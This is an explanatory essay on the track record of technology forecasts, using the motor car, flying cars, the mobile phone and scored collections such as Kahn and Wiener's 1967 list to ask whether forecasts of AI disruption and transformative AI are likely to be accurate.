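# Will AI Disrupt in the Ways People Expect? What Past Technology Forecasts Show

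## The question, and the ways a forecast can go wrong

Technology forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, who will use it and what will change once they do. Engineers, economists, governments and novelists have done it for well over a century, and many of their forecasts can now be checked. Some of the machines they predicted never became common. Smithsonian Magazine's *1923 Envisions the Two-Wheeled Flying Car of 1973* describes the "Helicar", a two-wheeled flying car that the magazine *Science and Invention* presented in May 1923 as a way to relieve New York's congested streets. Other machines became far more widely used than people expected. The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *Not even wrong* that many people dismissed the mobile phone as a toy, but billions went on to use one.

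Researchers, companies and governments now expect artificial intelligence to greatly change certain jobs and industries and to create certain dangers. If AI capabilities keep growing, will the disruption come where people expect it? *Capability* means what a technology can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. *Disruption* means a large change that a technology causes in work, markets, institutions or safety. A person can be right that capabilities will grow quickly and still be badly wrong about the disruption.

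### Four claims in one forecast

Someone might forecast that by 2032, AI will draft most commercial contracts and law firms will hire half as many junior lawyers. This forecast contains four claims. AI will be able to draft a sound contract (capability). Law firms will use it for most of their contracts (*adoption*, the spread of a technology into regular use by people and firms). The firms will respond by hiring fewer juniors rather than selling more contracts at a lower price (effect). All of this will have happened by 2032 (date).

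Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability an 80% chance, adoption 80% if the capability exists, the hiring effect 80% if firms adopt, and the date 80% if everything else is right. The whole forecast then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so it is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the forecaster was fairly confident of each claim. If the forecast fails, we also don't know from that alone which claim was wrong. Someone who finds in 2032 that firms are hiring as many juniors as ever can't conclude that AI is unable to draft contracts.

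Evans makes part of this separation by asking whether a new machine will get better and who would use it if it did. The engineering question sometimes has a firm answer. The Bell Rocket Belt, a jetpack, flew for 21 seconds because it burned almost a litre of fuel a second. Engineers knew in 1962 that half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes of fuel, which nobody can carry on their back. No comparable calculation exists for whether people will change their habits. That is a reason to expect forecasts of capability to be more accurate than forecasts of adoption or effect, though only the record of past forecasts can show whether they are.

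### The car

The motor car is a good example of how one of these claims can be right while another is wrong, because people wrote down what they expected of it before many of them had seen one. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a New York correspondent's newspaper article of August 24, 1899, took a bold view of adoption, predicting that "every man will have his own automobile" and that the horse would stop being the chief carrier of people's burdens. In the same year, according to True West, the *Literary Digest* said that the horseless carriage would never come into as common use as the bicycle. The United States then had about 4,000 cars and 10 million bicycles.

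The correspondent was much closer to the truth. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), the United States had 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 458,377 in 1910, 8.1 million in 1920 and 23.1 million in 1929. In 1922, the number of cars passed 10 million, which had been the number of bicycles in 1899.

The same correspondent was wrong about the kind of car, since the petrol engine won. The correspondent expected the "electromobile" to replace every other form of traction, with drivers buying a charge from street sockets by putting a nickel in a slot, and power stations lining the country roads. The guess was reasonable, because a contract for 4,200 electric vehicles had just come through, more than half the number of all the cars Americans had registered a year later.

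The article was right about some of the car's effects and wrong about others. The correspondent expected asphalt streets and far less filth once the horses had gone, and cities got both. The correspondent also expected motor traffic to be so quiet that nobody would need to go to the country for rest, but a great many people used the car to move out of the city.

The novelist H. G. Wells predicted the move outward when the United States had 23,000 cars, and he did it by reasoning from a mechanism. *Anticipations* (Wells, 1902) assumes that people will spend at most about an hour travelling each way between home and work. A city's radius is then the distance someone can cover in an hour, which is four miles on foot, perhaps eight with horses, and thirty with a service that averages that speed. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the land within reach grows from about 50 square miles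 to about 200 and then to more than 2,800. Wells concluded that by the year 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

Cities in 1900 were already congested with horses and carts, and several writers expected the car to solve the problem. Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* quotes a 1902 editorial in the magazine *The Car* whose writer thought traffic would improve by "one hundred percent", because the space taken up by horses would be free and everything would move faster. An undated item from Harper's Weekly's *The Elimination of the Horse* estimates that there would be room for at least 50% more vehicles.

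A carriage is shorter without a horse in front of it, but that eases traffic only if the number of vehicles stays about the same. American car registrations grew 57-fold between 1900 and 1910, and at that rate room for 50% more vehicles fills quickly. (The comparison is rough, since the registrations are national and leave out the horse-drawn vehicles that cars replaced.) In 1969 a writer named Appel, whose survey of transport the Federal Highway Administration has revisited, observed that cars capable of 100 miles an hour averaged closer to 10 on city streets. Anyone in 1899 who took seriously the forecast that cars would be widely adopted had reason to doubt that streets would flow freely.

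### Direction errors, timing errors and omissions

A *direction error* is a forecast of large change that names the wrong technology, use or effect. The forecasts about the electric car of 1899 and the free-flowing streets look like examples. Wells made a direction error too, in a footnote about flying. He was right that people would fly, but wrong to think it improbable that aircraft would ever seriously change transport.

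A *timing error* is a forecast that names the right development but gives the wrong date. Wells described the motorway fairly well, as a very wide special road for motor traffic, with the two directions separated and bridges instead of level crossings. He thought the process might begin within the decade, and he pictured an Englishman reading in the magazines of 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of such roads. In 1969, Appel was still writing about the construction of the American interstate system. Early handheld devices such as Apple's Newton and IBM's Simon belong here as well. Evans calls them "just too early" and says that anyone who followed the steady fall in the cost of computing could tell that pocket computers would eventually become useful and that it was worth waiting.

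Direction errors and timing errors are sometimes hard to tell apart. For most of the twentieth century, the 1899 forecast about electric cars counted as a direction error. Now that manufacturers sell electric cars in large numbers, someone could call it a timing error of more than a hundred years. The correspondent gave no date, and anyone can defend an undated forecast this way indefinitely.

An *omission* is an important development that a set of forecasts never mentions. Science fiction writers have worried about omissions more than most forecasters, and Garson O'Toole (2025) traces what they wrote in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*. Isaac Asimov remarked in 1953 that predicting an automobile in 1880 was easy but predicting a traffic problem was very hard. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would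 change courtship in America. Gardner Dozois, an editor, said in 1972 that most science fiction could predict the car, some could predict the drive-in cinema, and hardly any could predict how the drive-in would change teenagers' sexual behaviour.

Omissions are the hardest of these errors to measure because there is no forecast to score. Marking each of a hundred predictions true or false doesn't show what the list lacks. To find omissions, a critic has to list the developments that turned out to matter and look for each one among the forecasts. Scientific American does this in a small way when it looks back at Asimov's predictions and finds the Internet missing. Suppose that 60 of the hundred predictions came true, and that a historian names 20 major developments of the period, 8 of which are not among the predictions. The score of 60 doesn't reflect those 8 omissions, and the count of omissions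 depends on the historian, since another would have named a different 20 developments.

Whether something counts as an omission also depends on which forecasts are in the set. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile* never mentions traffic jams, so they are an omission if we consider that article alone. If we add the editorial in *The Car*, they become a direction error, because it discussed congestion and predicted that it would fall. If we also add Wells, who warned that wider streets feeding a junction would make the traffic there worse, then somebody did foresee at least part of the problem. Claims that nobody foresaw something therefore deserve little weight until someone has searched for exceptions, and Heinlein was right to qualify his with "so far as I know".

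### Keeping score

The *hit rate* is the share of forecasts that came true by their date. A forecast that came true five years late counts as a miss, just like a forecast of something that never happened, so the hit rate does not distinguish timing errors from direction errors. Easy forecasts also raise it, so someone who predicts only things that are almost certain to happen can score close to 100%.

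*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, each at 90% confidence, and 45 come true, a hit rate of 45%. About 90 should have come true, so the forecaster is overconfident by 45 percentage points. A second forecaster who made the same forecasts at 45% confidence would have the same hit rate but perfect calibration. Someone deciding how much money to stake on the forecasts would have done much better to listen to the second forecaster.

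Bad luck can't explain a gap of that size if the forecasts are independent. With a true chance of 90%, the number of hits in 100 tries has a standard deviation (its typical spread around the average) of 3, so 45 hits is fifteen standard deviations below the expected 90. Luck matters more in small sets. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes only ten forecasts at 90% will still get three or more wrong about 7% of the time. Forecasts about technology also often aren't independent. If a dozen predictions all assume cheap batteries, they can all fail if batteries stay expensive.

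Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, the set of past cases against which they judge a new one. The choice of class can decide the forecast. Someone in 1899 who grouped the car with the expensive amusements of the rich would have expected far less from it than someone who had the same facts but grouped it with the railway.

### Transformative AI

The largest forecasts about AI concern *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out this definition for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted a term that identified AI by its consequences rather than by its resemblance to a human mind.

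Because "comparable" leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
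- It is itself the main driver, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The condition about jobs concerns only what an AI system can do, so a system could meet it in testing even if few employers used it. The short definition is about the effect AI has on the world. Karnofsky grants that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thinks that anything meeting the longer one would "quite likely" meet the shorter. That judgment depends on whether such a system would be widely adopted and how large its effect would be, both of which are uncertain.

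Another difficulty is deciding how large a change would count. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most people who come across the definition imagine something too small, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to bring about a change on that scale. The objection seems right, and it means that two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

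Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036, at 10% or more. The outcome in 2036 can't show by itself whether that was a good estimate, because calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. Historical base rates don't settle the question either, because they depend on the period chosen. Karnofsky counts two such transitions in about 10,000 years, which gives a 0.4% chance for any twenty-year period. Counting only the one transition in the last 300 years gives about 7%, but this is surely too high, because that period starts at roughly the same time as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky relied mostly on detailed conversations with a few AI researchers about recent progress.

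### The kinds of evidence

Case histories, such as those of the flying car and the mobile phone, can show step by step how a forecast went wrong, but they can't show how often this happens because people remember the striking cases. Collections of scored forecasts do give a frequency, at least for predictions clear enough to score, but they mostly miss developments that forecasters didn't mention. Statistical tests of trends use *hindcasts*, in which a researcher applies a forecasting method to old data and compares the output with what happened next. These work best for quantities such as cost and performance, and are less useful for predicting what people will do with a cheaper machine. Theories of innovation offer reasons why the direction of technological change might be hard to foresee, but they are useful only as far as the historical record supports them. Tournaments on AI progress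 produce dated probabilities, so researchers can check their calibration directly, though only over a few years. Labour-market data let economists compare the jobs they expected AI to change with the jobs where pay or employment has changed, although AI isn't the only cause of those changes. Reports of harms allow the same comparison for accidents and misuse, but they include only what somebody noticed and wrote down.

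## Case histories: the flying car and the mobile phone

The Helicar of 1923 was one of many flying cars that people expected to own. In 1940 Henry Ford said that a combination of aeroplane and motor car was coming. In 1951 the magazine *Popular Mechanics* described a personal helicopter for two, small enough to land on a lawn. Turchin quotes the passage in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* and remembers being convinced, as a boy in the 1960s, that personal flying machines would arrive very soon. Miller, in *The Future Wants to Know*, recalls the Jetsons, a cartoon family who took to the air in 1962. Their story is set in 2062, so if the cartoon counts as a prediction, it still has 36 years to come true.

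These forecasters confused two machines. A *roadable aircraft* is a car with wings that needs a runway. The machine on the lawn has to take off straight up, which is much harder.

### The machines that flew

Engineers built several flying cars. In 1936 a test pilot landed one in a park in central Washington, D.C., folded back its rotor and drove it to the Department of Commerce, whose aviation bureau had commissioned it. Waldo Waterman flew his Arrowbile, a three-wheeled car with a detachable wing, in 1937. Convair flew a car with an aeroplane mounted on its roof in 1947 and hoped to sell 160,000 of them, but the prototype ran out of fuel and crashed that November.

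Moulton Taylor's Aerocar came closest to reaching a market. Taylor first flew it in 1949, and the American aviation authorities certified it in 1956. The driver folded the wings and tail into a trailer and towed it behind the car. The manufacturer Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found about half that number, and only six were built. Anyone who predicted in 1923 that a car would be able to fly was proved right within about 25 years.

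### Energy, noise and somewhere to land

A rotor holds a machine in the air by pushing air downwards. In an ideal rotor, the air passes through the disc at some speed v and reaches 2v in the stream below. The upward force T equals the mass of air moved each second (ρAv, where ρ is the density of air and A the area of the rotor) times that final speed, so T = 2ρAv². The power is T times v, which gives:

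P = √(T³ / (2ρA))

A 1,000 kg machine weighs 9,810 newtons. With a single rotor disc of 10 square metres (about 3.6 metres across) and air at sea level (1.225 kg per cubic metre), it needs √(9,810³ / 24.5), or about 196 kW, just to hover.

A 1,500 kg family car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 15 kW to overcome roughly 360 newtons of air resistance and 150 newtons of rolling resistance. This rough calculation assumes a drag coefficient of 0.3, a frontal area of 2.2 square metres and rolling resistance equal to 1% of the car's weight. Hovering therefore takes about 13 times the power, and five minutes of it uses enough energy to drive the car more than 110 km. Real rotors are less efficient than ideal ones, so the true gap is wider.

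A rotor with four times the area needs half the power, 98 kW, but it is 7 metres across, about as wide as three parking bays. A small rotor also has to push air down faster. In the example, the air below it reaches 40 metres per second, which is above hurricane force, and landing on a suburban lawn would send that wind towards the neighbours' houses. Small rotors are also loud because their blade tips have to move fast.

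Wings avoid most of this. The loaded Aerocar weighed about 950 kg, nearly the same as the machine in the example, and flew on an engine of about 107 kW. A light aircraft whose lift is ten times its drag uses only about twice as much energy per kilometre as the car. Energy use therefore largely explains why nobody commutes by air from their own lawn, but it explains very little of why Taylor couldn't find 500 buyers for the Aerocar.

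The need for a runway is a better explanation for that. Over 100 km, an Aerocar cruising at 160 km/h saves a little over 20 minutes compared with a car at 100 km/h. The owner could easily lose those minutes driving to the airfield and fitting the wings. Longer trips do save time overall, but someone rich enough to buy an Aerocar could buy an ordinary aeroplane and hire a car at the other end.

Flying also takes more skill than driving. An American private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flight training. Private and other small-scale flying in the United States has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. American roads have about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 2.3 million hours at an average of 35 mph. An hour in a light aircraft is therefore more than twenty times as likely to involve a fatal accident as an hour of driving, even though pilots have had much more training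 than drivers.

### Hall's case against the regulators

J. Storrs Hall thinks explanations like these place too little blame on governments. According to Thierer's *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*, Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?* argues that this future was within our grasp and "was stolen away from us". Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, in Hall's own voice, reports that he worked out whether a flying car would be worth more than it cost, and that his answer was "at least a qualified yes", given the right designs.

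Hall argues that we don't have flying cars because American energy use fell behind its long-run trend. The Roots of Progress describes this trend, which Hall calls the "Henry Adams Curve", as growth in total energy use of about 7% a year, enough to double it roughly every ten years. American growth fell below the curve in the 1970s, and energy use per person has stayed near 10 kW since. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall blames this stagnation on the failure to switch to nuclear power, which he blames on excessive regulation, and the regulation on "green fundamentalism". He also sees a pattern in the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. In a passage quoted in van Creveld's *Flying Cars*, he writes that technological change has slowed "with the notable exception of information technology", which needs little energy for what it does.

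The arithmetic gives Hall some support. Hovering for one hour a day at 196 kW averages 8 kW over the whole day, before engine losses. If everyone did that, energy use per person would nearly double, so personal helicopters can't become universal in a country whose energy use has stopped growing.

But flat energy use could be a result as well as a cause, since people use less energy when they don't own machines that need a lot of it. One reader of Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* doubts that energy use ever followed a single curve, and sees separate plateaus for the ages of wood, coal and oil. Seliger's (2020) simpler answer to Hall, in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, is that flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong.

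The dates are a bigger problem for Hall's argument, because energy use was still growing when shipments of light aircraft fell in the late 1940s. American manufacturers shipped about 35,000 in 1946, when the industry hoped wartime pilots would want to keep flying, but only about 3,500 in 1949. Energy use was also still growing in the years after 1956, when Taylor looked for his 500 buyers, and the aviation authorities had approved his machine.

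Regulation and lawsuits did hurt aviation later. Shipments of light aircraft recovered to about 17,800 in 1978, then fell to under 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed much of the fall on the cost of liability claims. Congress limited those claims in 1994, and by 2000 shipments had roughly tripled, which suggests that the manufacturers were at least partly right. But even in 1978, the best year of that era, American factories built about 500 cars for every light aircraft shipped. Removing the liability problem could plausibly have given the country several times as many small aeroplanes, but it wouldn't obviously have closed a 500-fold gap.

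Cost is a better explanation because it covers the whole period. In *Why Do Futurists Get So Much Wrong?* (Foundation for Economic Education, 2010), the economist Steven Horwitz argues that flying cars were too expensive for most Americans and that an equivalent of the highway system would probably have cost too much as well. Hall can still reply that aircraft stayed expensive because regulation stopped the experiments that would have made them cheap. Nobody can test this, but for his argument to hold, regulation's effect on cost must have been very large.

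### Electric air taxis

The flying car that takes off vertically has returned as the electric air taxi. Hovering uses a lot of power, so most designs lift off on several rotors and then fly on wings, hovering for only a minute or two at each end of the flight. Software does much of the balancing.

The companies' own dates have slipped. Uber planned commercial flights for 2023 but sold its air taxi division to Joby Aviation in 2020. The German company Volocopter meant to carry passengers during the 2024 Paris Olympics, but it didn't get European certification in time and filed for insolvency that December. China has moved fastest. Its regulator certified the design of EHang's pilotless two-seater in October 2023, and in March 2025 it licensed two operators to carry paying passengers, at first on short sightseeing trips. In the United States, neither Joby nor its rival Archer had a type certificate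 (the regulator's approval of a design) at the end of 2025. At that point, Joby was aiming to carry its first paying passengers in Dubai in 2026.

Even if these services succeed, it would be generous to say that the old forecasts were only early. The forecasts of 1923 and 1951 described a flying machine in the family's garage, whereas an air taxi belongs to a company and flies between fixed sites, much as commercial helicopters have done for decades.

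### Early predictions of the pocket telephone

Many people predicted the mobile phone. John Elfreth Watkins wrote in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in December 1900 that wireless telephone circuits would span the world within a century, and that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would talk to his wife in Chicago. In 1926 the inventor Nikola Tesla told *Collier's* that a man would carry his telephone in his vest pocket. In the same interview he predicted aircraft that would carry no fuel and receive their power wirelessly. The hero of Robert Heinlein's 1948 novel *Space Cadet* has a portable phone. In 1953 Mark Sullivan, who ran the Pacific Telephone company, expected people to carry a telephone as they carried a watch.

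None of them estimated what the device would cost or how many people would have one. By 1964 the idea was still not standard among forecasters. Evans's *Asking the wrong questions* discusses a survey of experts that the research organisation RAND ran that year, which covered household robots, machine translation and newspapers faxed to the home, but not mobile phones. Engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had by then been thinking about mobile phones for nearly twenty years, though.

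### From the car boot to the cell

AT&T's first mobile telephone service opened in St Louis in June 1946. American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025), which Tom Farley wrote in about 2007, describes equipment that weighed 80 pounds, filled the boot of a car and dimmed the headlights during a call. The whole city shared six radio channels. A powerful transmitter on a tall tower used up a channel for dozens of miles around. As late as 1967, according to the Bell Labs engineer Joel Engel (*The Early History of Cellular Telephone*), Manhattan had three channels in the main band, so three people could talk at a time.

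Two of Engel's predecessors at Bell Labs, Rae Young and Douglas Ring, had proposed a way round this in the late 1940s. They suggested dividing the city into small areas, or cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Neighbouring cells use different channels to avoid interference, but cells a few miles apart can use the same ones. When a car crosses from one cell to another, the network passes the call to the next transmitter and changes the channel, ideally without the caller noticing.

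Frenkiel (2010), another of the Bell Labs engineers, gives the capacity of the system they eventually designed, assuming 350 channels and a pattern of seven cells that repeats across the city. Each cell gets 50 channels, enough for about 1,600 subscribers because few of them call at the same moment. Cells a mile in radius can therefore serve about 600 subscribers per square mile. If interference forced the engineers to keep cells with the same channels twice as far apart, the pattern would need 28 cells and capacity would fall to about 100 subscribers per square mile.

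Small cells also made a hand-held phone possible. Under the old system, a phone sometimes had to transmit at 30 watts to reach a distant receiver, so it needed a car battery because a pocket-sized one couldn't supply enough power. In a cellular system, less than a watt was enough.

### Why it took until 1983

Cellular phones needed computers because each phone had to switch quickly among hundreds of channels and the network had to track thousands of moving vehicles. Engel recalls that radios of the late 1960s held each frequency steady with a crystal in its own small oven, so a phone with access to 800 channels would have needed 800 ovens. Digital circuits solved that problem, and the microprocessor, which reached the market in 1971, let the phone follow the network's instructions. Frenkiel's team had expected to need complex specialised chips but got a cheap general-purpose one instead.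 The steady fall in the cost of chips helped many other products at the time in the same way.

Mobile phones also needed radio spectrum, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controlled. The FCC turned down AT&T's requests and in 1958 gave the frequencies to new television channels. Ten years later, with many of those channels still unused, it reconsidered. One commissioner, Robert E. Lee, worried that every family might one day think it needed a car phone, and called this "frivolously using spectrum". He may have predicted demand better than the people who wanted to sell the phones.

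AT&T submitted its design in December 1971 and expected to offer service about five years later. Frenkiel writes that the development went smoothly, but that disputes over AT&T's monopoly delayed the service until 1983. Davis traces the proceedings through four different divisions of the spectrum in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*. AT&T estimated that the smaller allocation of 1982 raised the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the phone. Japan and the Scandinavian countries, which could read AT&T's published design, opened cellular networks first. Most of the delay was therefore due to computing until about 1970 and to American rules after that. AT&T's forecast was wrong by about seven years because the company misjudged a regulator.

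### The handset of 1973

On April 3, 1973, Motorola demonstrated a hand-held cellular phone that weighed nearly two pounds and ran for only minutes. Motorola's main business was radio for taxi fleets, police and repair crews, and it feared that an AT&T cellular monopoly would take those customers. Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone* explains that Motorola had a rival network, but its managers knew that matching AT&T's network would not persuade the FCC to license several companies in each market, so they needed something more striking.

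American Heritage adds that nobody at the time thought hand-held phones would become widespread. If that is right, Motorola built the forerunner of the world's most widely used electronic device partly to impress a regulator. The sceptics seemed right for years, as most cellular phones were still car phones until the mid-1990s, according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025).

### The 900,000 forecast

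According to the best-known story about the mobile phone, AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many Americans would have one by 2000, and left the business after McKinsey predicted 900,000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times the forecast.

*American Heritage* gives this account and dates the commission to 1980, but it doesn't reproduce or cite McKinsey's report. *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, gives the same number but doesn't mention McKinsey. In 1981, it says, the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found a projection of 900,000 American subscribers in papers that AT&T had filed with the FCC. Both versions could be true if AT&T filed McKinsey's forecast. In a third version, from the newsletter *So What?*, 900,000 was the forecast for the whole world.

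Davis reports a much higher estimate, which is harder to reconcile with the story. When companies first applied for licences, in 1982, the conventional estimate of the market was 2% of the population, based on AT&T's own trial in Chicago. That would have been about 4.6 million people, five times the famous figure of 900,000. AT&T probably did have a forecast of 900,000 at some point, since two accounts agree on the number and the country. But the claim that McKinsey wrote it rests on later retellings, and the industry had the higher estimate by 1982.

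It is also doubtful that AT&T willingly gave up its licences when the government broke up the company in 1984, as American Heritage says. Davis writes that the court settlement classed cellular as a local service, so it went to the new regional companies. McCaw read the same forecast of 900,000 and came to the opposite conclusion. He bought licences at about $4.50 per resident of the areas they covered, and even used AT&T's data to persuade bankers to lend. A decade later AT&T bought his company for more than $11 billion.

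A Motorola forecast is a better documented example of how badly the industry underestimated demand in 1980. Time's *Shocker: In 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be in 2000* describes a table that the magazine *Electronic Business* printed in November 1980, in which Motorola projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. Time unfairly compares this with the 109 million users in the whole country. If the ten markets had a quarter of those users, the forecast was still too low by a factor of about 130.

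### How the forecasts improved

Forecasts were still too low after the phones went on sale, but by a smaller margin. Most of these figures come from American Heritage, which gives both the forecast and the outcome. The first row comes from a survey in Davis.

| Forecast | For | Predicted | Actual | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 local systems, mid-1980s | 6 months after launch | various | various | 14% |
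| *Fortune*, 1984 | end of 1989 | 1 million | 3.5 million | 3.5 times |
| Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, 1990 | 2000 | 56–67 million | 109 million | 1.6–1.9 times |
| Herschel Shosteck Associates, 1994 | 2004 | 60–90 million | 182 million | 2–3 times |

The ten-year forecast of 1990 was more accurate than the five-year forecast of 1984, probably because its makers had watched real customers for seven years. Demand also exceeded the forecast in Australia, where the national telephone company expected at launch to have 200,000 users within a decade but had 250,000 in under three years (Corner, 2013).

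Price accounts for much of the error. A mobile phone cost $2,500 in 1984, according to Fortune's *When cell phones were a hot new industry* (2020), and the magazine's writer that year listed prices staying high among the risks. SBN Online puts the average monthly bill at $95 in 1988 and about $40 in 1999, a fall of about 70% after inflation. Base stations are expensive, so each new subscriber lowers the cost for the others, and lower prices attract more subscribers. A forecaster could therefore make a sensible estimate of demand at 1980 prices and still underestimate the market by a factor of a hundred.

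Some people inside AT&T did expect a broad market. In *Advanced Mobile Phone Service*, Young (1979) wrote that cellular technology would make mobile phone service affordable to "a sizable segment of the public". In 1991 AT&T surveyed more than 1,000 people and estimated that over half of American households would be interested in a personal, pocket-sized phone service once it had been widely available for ten years. The company had screened the respondents, which may have inflated the result, but the estimate was about right.

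### What people did with the phones

Forecasters who got the numbers right could still be wrong about the uses. Nokia sold a phone that was also a hand-held computer in 1996, and camera phones followed in 2000. By 2001, Evans recalls, it was obvious that everyone would have a phone connected to the internet, but people in the industry were talking about Nokia, Microsoft, AOL and the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo. Their discussions gave no hint of the iPhone or Snapchat. In 2006, David Pogue of the *New York Times* wrote that Apple would "probably never" make a phone, but Apple announced one within months. Scientific American reprints his prediction among other famous mistakes.

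Farley makes the same kind of mistake at the end of his history. Writing in about 2007, when there were two billion mobile subscribers worldwide, he expected internet voice calls to be the most significant use of software on mobiles by the end of the decade. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* argues that such mistakes are normal, and that people usually use a technology in ways its inventors didn't have in mind.

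### The two cases claim by claim

The four claims from the contract example separate the two histories fairly cleanly.

| | Flying car | Mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right for a car with wings; a vertical machine flies too, but needs far more power | Right, and early |
| Adoption | Much too high | Much too low |
| Effect | Hardly tested, because so few people flew | Calls on the move foreseen; the pocket computer mostly missed |
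| Date | Wrong wherever anyone gave one | About seven years too early for the American launch |

In both cases, engineers predicted what they could build better than anyone predicted who would buy it. The table also includes an error outside the usual three kinds, which are direction, timing and omission. The forecast of 900,000 named the right technology and the right date but got the scale wrong, which for an investor was the most expensive mistake of all.

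### Chosen because they are striking

Writers tell these two stories together because one forecast was far too high and the other far too low. A different pair would teach a different lesson. AT&T launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in Pittsburgh in 1970 and expected a million sets by 1980, but it never had more than a few hundred customers. Motorola, after its low forecast in 1980, backed the satellite phone company Iridium, which opened in November 1998 and went bankrupt nine months later with about 20,000 subscribers. Someone who knew only about the Picturephone and Iridium would conclude that telephone companies always overestimate demand.

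Successful forecasts are less fun to repeat than failed ones. *The Future That Never Was*, the *Popular Mechanics* collection that includes the lawn helicopter, also has a 1937 prediction that people might one day cook at home with high-frequency radio waves. Turchin points out that this prediction came true spectacularly.

The same selection happens within a single case. In the early 1980s, one estimate for mobile phones was 900,000 subscribers and another was 2% of the population, and the lower one became famous. Measuring how often experts miss by a factor of a hundred requires a complete list of old predictions, including the dull ones.

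## Collections of old forecasts, scored against what happened

Several researchers have collected all the predictions they could find from a single book, writer or period, and judges then decided which ones came true. In most of these collections, fewer than half did. The exact share depends a lot on how strict the judges are.

### American predictions, 1890–1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. This standard is lenient because a prediction from 1900 could still count as a success if the world was slowly moving towards it in 1976. Counting only the predictions that had already come true would give a lower share.

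Forecasts of a technology's effects did significantly worse than forecasts of the technology itself, as we would expect from the contract example.

Wise also found that people who predicted things would stay as they were did no better or worse than people who predicted change. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the field concerned was not related to it at all. AT&T and Motorola fit this pattern, since they knew more about telephones than almost anyone and still forecast badly.

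### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on five years of work at Kahn's Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

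Albright recruited eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that each judge separately scored every forecast from 1 to 5, with 1 for "Bingo", 2 for "Okay", 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 for forecasts that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average score was 2 or lower.

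Under this rule, a forecast could fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. If seven said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet", the average would be 17 ÷ 8, or 2.125, which is too high to pass. The share of forecasts that most of the panel accepted may therefore have been somewhat higher than 45%.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to the home. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The list also includes two-way pocket phones as a possibility, which the experts in RAND's survey three years earlier had missed.

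Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar division in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They collected forecasts of 2020 technology published in the 1990s by writers on future warfare, and expert assessors compared them with achievements reported in the open literature. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

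Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy of their set of forecasts as quite high, which makes their study an exception among these. One plausible reason is that armies plan and pay for equipment decades ahead, whereas nobody planned the mass adoption of mobile phones. A well-informed writer in 1995 could therefore partly describe military programmes that already existed.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

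Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each of the 100 innovations, one could find a responsible opinion that it had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000. They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they were overconfident by 45 to 50 percentage points.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities, shows how costly such confidence is. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave each innovation a 92.5% chance and saw 45 of them arrive would score:

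0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.925)² ≈ 0.47

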